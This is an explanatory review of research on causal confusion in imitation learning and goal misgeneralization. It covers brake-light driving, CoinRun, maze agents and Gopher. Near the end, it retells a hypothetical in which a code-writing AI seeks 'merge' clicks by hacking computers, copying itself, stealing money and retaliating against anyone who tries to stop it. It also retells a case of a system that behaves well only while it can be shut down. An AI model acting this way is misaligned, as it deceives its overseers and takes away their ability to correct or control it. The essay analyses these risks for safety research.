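# Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization as evidence that spurious correlations threaten AI safety

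## Causal confusion: imitators that mistake an effect for a cause

Causal confusion occurs when a machine-learning system trained to imitate an expert relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them. The system then performs badly when it acts on its own. Goal misgeneralization is a related failure in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, one that coincided with the intended goal during training. Both matter for AI safety because a system can have either fault and still appear to behave correctly during training. Researchers dispute how far either failure is really about cause and effect, and the dispute began with imitation learning.

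In supervised learning, engineers give a program inputs paired with correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match. The algorithm usually relies on empirical risk minimization, which means choosing, from all the functions the program could compute, the one with the lowest average error on the training data. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of correct outputs. An agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior brought more of it. The rule that turns an agent's observations into actions is called its policy. Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning to learn a policy. Engineers record an expert and train a network to predict the expert's action from what is observable at each moment.

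Empirical risk minimization does not distinguish the causes of an outcome from other variables that correlate with it. A barometer needle drops before a storm because low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the rain. Low pressure is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. A program that forecasts rain from the needle will therefore do well, but pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain. Pushing the needle is an intervention, written do(X), which means setting the variable X from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. A spurious correlation is an association in the training data that fails when circumstances change, because neither variable causes the other in the way the learner relies on. Such a change is called a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system encounters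 in use.

Behavioral cloning has a built-in distribution shift because the policy trains on recorded situations that the expert's actions led to, but after deployment its own actions determine what it observes next.

### The brake-light car

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two networks of the same design learn to imitate a human driver. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but the network that sees the dashboard drives worse on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

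Suppose the recording has 100 frames, and the driver brakes for a pedestrian in frames 21 to 35 and again in frames 61 to 75. The light in each frame shows what the driver did one frame earlier, so it is on in frames 22 to 36 and 62 to 76. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then 96 percent accurate. It is wrong only in the two frames where braking begins and the light is still off, and the two where braking has stopped and the light is still on. But if the rule controls the car, the car never brakes for anybody, because the light is off at the start and stays off until the car brakes.

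A rule based on pedestrians would make no errors if the network detected them perfectly. If the network misjudges whether a pedestrian is present in 6 of the 100 frames, empirical risk minimization selects the rule based on the light instead.

In this recording, the driver brakes in 28 of the 30 frames with the light on, or 93 percent, and in 2 of the 70 frames with it off. Suppose instead that a passenger switches the light on and off at random. The driver, who is watching the road, brakes in about 30 percent of frames whether the light is on or off. The probability of braking is therefore 0.93 given that the light is on, but about 0.30 given do(light on).

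### The causal graph

De Haan and colleagues write X for everything the learner observes at one moment, A for the expert's action at that moment, and Z for the previous observation and action together. In their causal graph, arrows run from Z to every component of X, and from some components of X to A. The components that don't cause A, like the dashboard light, are nuisance variables.

Z can act as a confounder when a driver brakes for a pedestrian. A moment ago, the pedestrian was in the road and the driver's foot was on the brake, which turned on the light. The driver is braking now because the pedestrian is still there. The light and the present braking therefore have a common ancestor in the previous moment, so they correlate even though the light has no influence on the driver. Once the clone takes over, the previous action is the clone's own and the correlation no longer holds. De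 Haan and colleagues define "causal misidentification", the term their text uses for the title's "causal confusion", as the phenomenon whereby "cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions".

In their graph, any shift in what the learner observes amounts to an intervention on X, because something other than the expert's usual history has set X. They therefore require the policy to model p(A | do(X)), the distribution of the expert's actions when the observation is set from outside, which makes it robust to every such shift. They also prove that a model can match p(A | do(X)) everywhere only if it has the right graph. An intervention cuts all the arrows into X, after which the components of X that are independent of A are exactly those with no arrow to A. Two models with the same p(A | do(X)) therefore have the same independences and the same arrows to A. The proof assumes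 faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the probabilities also appears in the graph.

### The experiments

To test for this failure, the authors gave the learner one extra piece of information, the expert's previous action, in five standard tasks. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the previous action was an extra number in the input. In three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown), it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The comparison policies used the same networks and demonstrations, but received random noise in place of the extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the plain game image in the Atari games.

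All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. As the number of demonstrations increased, the comparison policies' rewards approached the expert's. The confounded policies, which received extra information, needed many more demonstrations to get there or failed completely. In Pong, the clearest case, the confounded policy had lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played. Measurements from MountainCar may explain why policies rely on the extra input, which in that case is the previous action. The previous action shares 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action, while the two variables that cause that action share 0.377 and 0.707 bits. By this measure, the previous action is a better predictor than one of the true causes.

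De Haan and colleagues added the nuisance variable by hand, so these results don't show how often ordinary inputs contain one. To address that question, they use driving data from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, in which Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) cloned driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's own past trajectory as input. The policy with history had lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out data, 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove worse. It covered a distance of 144.92 against 268.95 and needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30. It also had more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38, though with wide margins (±5.72 and ±2.55). Wang and colleagues had already reported that history hurt behavioral cloning. De Haan and colleagues attributed this to causal confusion and called the figures strong evidence that the problem is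 common in realistic settings.

The figures show that a policy can predict better and drive worse, but they do not isolate the cause. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at what such policies learn in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They trained simulated robots on joint positions from the last two frames, with velocities hidden, and measured how well a robot's past actions predicted its next one. In Hopper the prediction error was 8.60 (in thousandths) for the expert and 1.07 for the clone, so the clone was repeating itself far more than the expert did. Some simulated cheetahs never started to move. Yet seeing two frames instead of one raised the reward in five of the six tasks. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it rose from 363 to 592, where the expert scored 2,428. De Haan and colleagues had called worse performance from more information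 the "give-away symptom" of causal confusion. These robots copied themselves without showing that symptom, because the second frame also carried information they needed.

### The objection: nothing is hidden

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that cloned policies come to rely on their own past actions, but deny that this is a causal problem. They start from the standard definition that two variables X and A are unconfounded if observing X gives the same distribution over A as setting X would, that is, if p(A | do(X)) = p(A | X). The supposed confounder Z consists of the previous observation and action, both of which are recorded. Spencer and colleagues found no true confounder in the setups of the 2019 paper, "as all variables are observed".

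The graph supports them. Every path from Z to the expert's present action runs through X, so once X is known, it makes no difference whether the usual history or an intervention produced it. In the 100 frames above, 0.93 and 0.30 differed only because the calculation left out the pedestrian. The driver brakes in every frame with a pedestrian and in no others, so the correct conditional probability given both the pedestrian and the light doesn't depend on the light. A learner that found this probability would be safe, and it wouldn't need causal reasoning to find it.

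Spencer and colleagues attribute the learner's failure to find the correct rule to finite data, a misspecified model, or both. The light rule and the pedestrian rule agree on 96 frames and differ on only 4. A model is misspecified if none of the functions it can compute matches the expert, so some error must remain, and it collects in the rare frames where the expert changes what he is doing. Feedback then compounds the error, because a wrong action becomes part of the next input and the policy drifts into situations the expert seldom or never demonstrated. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right action for each input stays the same. If a policy errs at a rate ε on the expert's data, its total error over T steps can grow as T²ε, whereas a policy that had learned to recover would keep to a multiple of Tε. At an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps,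 Tε is 1 mistake and T²ε is 100, or one at every step.

As evidence, they report that plain behavioral cloning does well on the usual benchmarks, and that weak results in earlier papers, including the 2019 paper, became "reasonable" with stronger optimization and different networks. However, the policies in their main table do not receive the previous action as input, so this test repeats the 2019 paper's comparison condition. The appendix adds the previous action for some tasks. All scores are average rewards after training on 25 expert demonstrations, and higher is better.

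| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 | not reported |
| Pong, Enduro, UpNDown | not reported | not reported | not reported |

MountainCar is the only task in which both groups report a policy with the previous action in its input, and the extra input did no harm there, which supports the objection. In Walker2d and Ant, the extra input appeared to do harm, but the margins of error are too wide to draw a conclusion. Spencer and colleagues report no figures with the confounded input for Hopper or the Atari games. Their empirical case against the 2019 results is therefore weaker than the main table suggests, though their conceptual case does not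 depend on these scores.

The argument from Spencer and colleagues depends on a condition they state. Cloning finds the right conditional probability given unlimited data and full support, meaning that every combination of inputs occurs in the demonstrations. A competent driver never produces frames in which a pedestrian has been close for two seconds and the brake is still off. p(A | X) is therefore undefined for those frames, however long the recording, but p(A | do(X)) is still defined, because one could put the driver in that position and observe what they do. Spencer and colleagues class such cases as the hard regime of covariate shift, in which the learner has to go back to the expert.

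The two camps now hardly differ on whether the 2019 setup contains a hidden variable. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022), which de Haan co-led, describes the 2019 work as assuming a fully observed state and distinguishes it from the problem of a hidden confounder. The terms are still used loosely, however. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) refers to "observed confounders" and characterizes causally confused agents by low error on recorded data and poor performance in use, a combination that covariate shift alone can produce.

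### When the confounder really is hidden

Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can perform poorly even with infinite data if the expert acts on something the learner cannot observe.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the demonstrations the probability of a prize given that box 1 is open is 1. An imitator without that knowledge picks at random, so its probability of a prize given do(open box 1) is 1/2. A model fitted to the demonstrations still predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box the imitator picks. If the imitator had the expert's knowledge, the two probabilities would be equal, which is the situation Spencer and colleagues describe.

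The error compounds over many steps. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. An imitator that lacks the forecast but sees its own past speed can treat its fast driving as evidence that the road is clear. Their simpler example is a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 1 at random and wins nothing. The probability that arm 1 is best should fall from 1/5 to 1/13, but an imitator that fits the demonstrations perfectly raises it to 1/3. It counts its own pull as evidence, because in the demonstrations a pull of arm 1 was six times as likely if that arm was best. This outweighs the evidence from the failure, which is three times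 as likely if arm 1 is not best. Each further failed pull of arm 1 doubles the imitator's odds on it against each of the other arms.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this game for 2,000 pulls. In some settings, the cloned policy kept pulling its first arm to the end and did no better than chance. Policies that learned from the consequences of their own actions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Two of the researchers, Choudhury and Bagnell, also wrote the 2021 objection, and they still count the 2019 paper as a study of covariate shift and treat missing information as a separate problem.

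Spencer and colleagues suggest measuring covariate shift and correcting for it, for instance by giving more weight to the demonstrated situations that the learner meets most often. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) construct a case where this cannot work because the imitator cannot observe what the expert acts on. A robot makes a single choice between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm air, and a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes are equally good on average, and the expert takes whichever it is facing. The imitator cannot sense which way it faces, but it has a compass whose needle is deflected by the wind. Cloning produces a policy that follows the compass. In training, its success rate is 0.688, slightly below the expert's 0.750. When the wind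 blows three quarters of the time, its rate drops to 0.396, while the expert's is 0.583.

These demonstrations include every combination of inputs, and errors cannot compound because there is only one decision. Tagor and colleagues prove that any method that only reweights the demonstrated situations returns the same compass-following policy. The fault is in the conditional probability, which was right for the old wind but is wrong for the new one.

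The diagnoses therefore differ on what more data would do. The harm from a nuisance variable should shrink to nothing as demonstrations accumulate if the input contains everything relevant, the network can represent the expert, and the demonstrations cover the situations it will meet. If the model is misspecified or coverage has gaps, the harm can stop shrinking before it reaches zero. If there is a hidden confounder, even the policy that best fits the data may be wrong. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, add that a set of policies may then be indistinguishable from the expert's on the recorded data, some of them possibly catastrophic.

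In some tasks from the 2019 experiments, the confounded policy caught up after many more demonstrations, as the finite-data account predicts. The outright failures are harder to interpret, because a larger dataset might have fixed them and poor coverage would look the same. Misspecification and hidden confounding can also describe the same failure. If the network that gets the pedestrian wrong in 6 frames of 100 does so because the camera is too blurred to show what the driver saw, Spencer and colleagues would call the model misspecified, since partial observability prevents it from matching the expert's policy. In causal terms, the pedestrian is a partly hidden common cause of the brake light and the braking. On either description, a longer recording from the same camera would leave the car relying on its brake light.

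## Goal misgeneralization: capable agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent with a misgeneralized goal still looks skillful, whereas a car that follows its own brake light visibly drives badly. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game and then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

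The reward was correct throughout, because the agent earned it only by touching the coin. But in every training level, going for the coin and going to the far right led to the same behavior. Going right was a proxy goal, one that earns high reward in training because it coincides there with the intended goal. This is possible because of underspecification, in which several learned functions fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs.

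*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates underspecification with an assistant that learns a traveler's tastes from two past bookings. It scores each flight by weighting its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The traveler's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. For her first booking she paid 7 for a nonstop night flight. She could have paid 4 for a night flight with one stop, or 8 for a daytime flight with one stop. Her weights give these three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 give them 9, 1 and 3, so they also pick the flight she took, and they match her second booking too. But an assistant with those weights will choose expensive night flights in future, which she dislikes.

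### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a retitled 2022 revision of the team's earlier paper, adds a formal definition with two conditions. The policy must earn a low reward in the new environment, and its behavior there must look more like that of an "agent" than that of a "device". An agent acts to bring about some goal, while a device follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. The paper compares the two by calculating how probable the observed behavior would be for each of many possible agents with different goals, then taking a weighted average, called the agent mixture. The same calculation over many possible devices gives the device mixture. The behavior counts as goal-directed if it is more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

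The team tried this on a simulated 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed to resemble each kind of failure. Some paths led straight to the goal's position in training, although the goal had since moved. The calculation gave these a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. Paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorized route scored 0.0674. Paths to the goal's true position also scored 0.9999, so only the reward condition distinguishes a wrong goal from the right one. Koch and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose. In a game like CoinRun, researchers therefore still have to judge whether an agent is pursuing a goal by watching it play.

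Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system, not just reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little tuning (such as a better prompt or brief further training) compared with learning it from scratch. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, a model is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behavior is consistent with a different goal instead. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally. Both teams borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behavior.

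The agent-and-device definition can count an agent as misgeneralizing its goal even if the agent could not have pursued the intended one, while Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability. The CoinRun agent may be a borderline case. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained controllers to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. A controller that received the screen as input handed over 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. A controller that received only the agent's internal features handed over 6.1 percent of the time with the coin in view and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If they are right, it is unclear whether a little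 tuning would make the agent collect coins.

Capability misgeneralization, by contrast, is a loss of competence in a new situation. When the team behind CoinRun's test levels changed the contrast of the agent's images, the agent lost its ability to play well rather than pursuing a different goal.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward. An agent that games its specification does something its designers dislike but scores highly on the reward they wrote. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on that same reward once the situation changes. One can therefore tell the two apart by checking what reward the bad behavior would have earned in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both can happen in one system, if designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then misgeneralizes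 that goal.

### Coins, mazes and keys

Koch and colleagues also trained agents on versions of CoinRun that placed the coin at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. The failure became rarer as this share rose, and even 2 percent greatly reduced it. Shah and colleagues replicated the basic failure and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, so the agent probably ran into the coins it collected by accident. When they trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it learned to collect coins wherever they were.

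The 2 percent figure does not hold for other tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three grid tasks and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal called for different behavior. In two of them, agents kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10 percent. In the third, about 1 percent was enough to stop this. The researchers also prove that training can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy when the share is small. Suppose total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average reward is within 0.05 of the best possible. If the two goals diverge in 1 level out of 20, a policy that pursues only the proxy loses at most 1 in that level and nothing in the others, so its average is within 0.05 of the best and training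 may stop there.

In the first of two maze experiments, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The same team trained a related network with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this network on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them, and three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy.

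Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, out of 128 at one point in the network, whose activity tracked the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The network could clearly pursue the intended goal, as Shah and colleagues require. But its behavior did not fit any single wrong goal, since it went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

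The second maze experiment removed position as a cue. In the 2022 version, the agent learned to reach a randomly placed yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), so it had generalized by color rather than shape. Neither choice is wrong in itself, because training was consistent with both goals. The outcome depended on the agent's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others.

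In the remaining task, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Collecting keys had been a good strategy when keys were scarce, and it gave the agent a goal to pursue more often than opening chests did.

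Koch and colleagues returned to CoinRun to locate the wrong goal within the agent. Each agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward from the current state and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to value the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the actor kept moving right and passed through 100 percent of the time (n = 114). The actor and critic had learned different proxies, so even a critic with the correct values would not guarantee that the actor had the correct goal.

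### When the evidence was available

One might object that the CoinRun agent had no way of knowing that the coin was what mattered. Koch and colleagues reply that this ambiguity is the problem, and that realistic environments are likely to contain many such proxies. Some of the examples from Shah and colleagues are less open to this objection, because the agent had evidence that could have corrected its goal.

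In one of these, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a 3D world in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for correct visits and lost reward for incorrect ones, and it could observe its past rewards. In training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following even as its reward fell, and it did far worse than a random policy. Nobody had designed the agent to fail this way, but training did push it to keep track of the expert, because part of the training objective was to predict the expert's position.

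In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a grid with apples, shields and monsters that chase it. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once they are gone. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. In games of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than agents trained on the longer games. Their training data was enough to distinguish the goal of collecting apples from that of collecting shields, because they had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. Training on games of 100 steps removed the problem.

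In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns 1 for each tree it chops and keeps learning for as long as it acts, so there is no separate test phase. The grid holds up to ten trees, and new ones appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree is about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the grid and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back after the last one was gone, it never recovered. The agent's situation changed because its chopping improved, without anyone altering the environment.

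Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They instructed it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking for the value of each unknown and answering once all the values were known. They also gave it ten sample dialogues, each with two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question. Gopher could equally be described as copying the format of the samples, and their definition of goal misgeneralization does not distinguish between the two descriptions.

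Their last language-model example is doubtful by their own account. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had consisted mostly of innocent questions, "give an informative answer" would have been a proxy for the intended goal. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this advice, in which case the reward would be at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings for such answers were noisy, which makes it hard to tell what reward the advice would have earned in training, and so whether the goal or the reward was at fault.

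Shah and colleagues also extend the term to image classifiers. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to report cancer if the photograph contained a ruler, which they interpret as a goal of detecting rulers. On this reading, an ordinary spurious correlation in a classifier counts as goal misgeneralization, and "goal" means little more than "what the program responds to".

### Why competence makes the failure more dangerous

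Koch and colleagues argue that the worst an incompetent agent can do is cause an accident, as when a self-driving car fails to brake. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The anti-expert experiment supports this most clearly. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, while the skillful follower ended well below zero. CoinRun does not show the effect, because an agent scores zero whether it runs past the coin or dies on the way.

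Shah and colleagues extend the argument to catastrophe by comparing two very capable systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has a different goal but behaves well for as long as its designers can stop it, because it knows they will shut it down if it misbehaves. The two behave identically in training, so even a perfect reward cannot determine which one training will produce.

Their more concrete story is about a system that writes software. Programmers compare pairs of its proposed code changes, and training strengthens whatever produces the changes they judge better. When a change is good enough, a programmer clicks a "merge" button to accept it. The designers want useful code, but the system has learned the goal of getting people to click "merge". Both goals lead to the same behavior as long as writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. The system also has access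 to the internet, and from reading it comes to understand that it is a neural network under human supervision. It then finds other ways to get clicks. It hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, and the copies steal billions of dollars. The system uses the money to pay people to merge changes whatever they contain, and it empties the bank account of anyone who tries to stop it.

Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The story assumes more than the experiments have shown. Its AI system has to keep one goal while its methods change completely, whereas the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied switched between goals depending on distance. The system also has to make long-term plans and conceal them, which no agent in these experiments did. Tree Gridworld is the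 nearest parallel, because there too the agent's growing skill created the situation in which the goals diverged.

Even without this scenario, the failure weakens one kind of argument that a system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes arguments based on incentives, which hold that a system should have the intended goal because training rewarded that goal. Goal misgeneralization is a serious difficulty for these arguments because it is unclear how developers could show that training covered enough of the situations the system may meet.

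No one knows how often goal misgeneralization would occur in practice. Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show it, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is. They propose to measure its frequency by taking features that never vary in training, changing them one at a time, and counting how many changes lead to a wrong goal. One such feature is the coin's position in CoinRun. Another, in their hypothetical example of a scheduling assistant that learns to book its user's dinners with friends in restaurants, is the absence of a pandemic during training.

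## Whether goal misgeneralization is a causal problem that scale leaves in place

The standard test for goal misgeneralization moves the coin and leaves the rest of the level unchanged. This is an intervention, so the test is a causal experiment, but the researchers who designed these tests rarely describe the failure itself in causal terms. How the failure is described affects what one expects from larger models. If it is a kind of causal confusion, more data of the same kind may not fix it, because such data may never separate a cause from whatever occurs alongside it. If training covered too few kinds of situation, more varied data may be enough.

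### Who uses a causal account

Langosco and colleagues explain the CoinRun and maze results by underspecification. For goal misgeneralization to occur, they say, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but much less, or not at all, afterwards. Neither condition involves causation. They mention causes only once, when they suggest that invariant prediction could lead a model to "the true cause" of its reward. Invariant prediction means learning only those relationships that stay the same across several training environments.

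Shah and colleagues likewise describe the training feedback as underspecified. They treat spurious correlations in image classifiers as examples of goal misgeneralization rather than as its explanation. Similarly, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare it to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that happens to work. However, they locate the shortcut in the reward function the agent seems to follow, not in its policy.

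Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) use a causal account in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They study reward models, networks trained on people's comparisons to predict how good a behavior is. In one task, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to its destination and stops, still water predicts success, although stopping anywhere would also still the water. If a reward model gives high scores to still water, it is treating a feature that accompanies success as a cause of the reward. Chen and colleagues call this reward confusion and say that causal confusion can also make agents pursue wrong goals, citing CoinRun as an example. Some alignment researchers go further and regard goal misgeneralization as a direct consequence of causal confusion, which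 arises when the accompanying feature is easier to learn than the cause.

### Where the causal account fits

The coin example fits this account well. Touching the coin triggers the reward, and the end wall just happens to be next to it throughout training. Although the agent acted on the world instead of watching an expert, it could do little in training to separate the coin from the wall, because it controlled only its own position and not the coin's.

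Causal confusion is a poor explanation for an agent that collects too many keys, because keys really do cause reward. In a maze with three keys and six chests, a fourth key would let the agent open one more chest, but in a maze with six keys and three chests, it would be useless. An agent could know exactly how keys, chests and rewards are connected and still keep collecting keys, if training had led it to value them for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues call this an instrumental goal and compare it to human evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Food, like keys, is a real means to what was selected for, rather than a spurious correlate of it. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy, which suggests that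 valuing a means can be useful until circumstances change.

The maze with the gem and the line raises a different difficulty. Nothing in training determined whether color or shape brought the reward, so it is hard to say that the agent misidentified a cause. The designers could put a yellow gem into the maze and see whether touching it earns a reward, but the result would depend on the rule they had chosen for gems.

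In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated what decides such cases. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a single score, and for 89.7 percent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though training had never made them choose between objects.

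Shape usually mattered more than color, unlike in the earlier maze, where the agent preferred the yellow gem. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. Both orders have the same tasks and causes of reward, so causal structure can't explain the difference.

Causal confusion is therefore at most one cause of goal misgeneralization. Even if scale removed causal confusion, agents could still learn to value means as ends in themselves or generalize according to the wrong feature.

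### The argument that more data will not help

The argument that scale leaves causal confusion in place took shape in 2022, when developers built language models mainly by training them to predict a fixed body of text. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train large models by empirical risk minimization on a large, varied and fixed dataset.
2. The data leave out some causes of the events they describe. No model can then predict perfectly, and the best predictions rely on whatever correlates with the missing causes.
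3. More data of the same kind will not remove these correlations, because they do improve predictions.
4. Developers then use the model to make decisions, and its own actions create situations in which the correlations fail.
5. The model will therefore fail in those situations. It may lose competence, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal if the confusion affects how it represents its goal.

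Suppose that people buy ice cream with probability 0.9 when it is sunny and 0.1 when it is not, and wear shorts with probability 0.8 when it is sunny and 0.2 when it is not. Wearing shorts has no effect on whether they buy ice cream. A model is given data on what people wear and buy, but not on the weather. In a town that is sunny half the time, 80 percent of the people wearing shorts are observed on sunny days, so the probability of buying ice cream given shorts is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In a town that is sunny a fifth of the time, only 50 percent of the people wearing shorts are observed on sunny days, so the probability is 0.50.

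| Probability of buying ice cream | Sunny half the time | Sunny a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Given shorts | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Given no shorts | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Given do(shorts) | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Given do(no shorts) | 0.50 | 0.26 |

If the training data contain equal numbers of people from both towns, the best single prediction for someone in shorts is about 0.65. That is too low for one town and too high for the other, and a million more records in the same proportions would not change it. Labeling each record with its town would let the model learn the correct predictions, 0.74 and 0.50. But even these are a bad guide to action, because an ice cream seller who handed out free shorts would sell no more in either town.

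The example supports only part of the conclusion. A seller who hands out shorts still has the goal of selling ice cream but is bad at achieving it. The confusion would produce a wrong goal only if it were about what earns the reward, as in CoinRun, and not just about how to get it.

### Objections and replies

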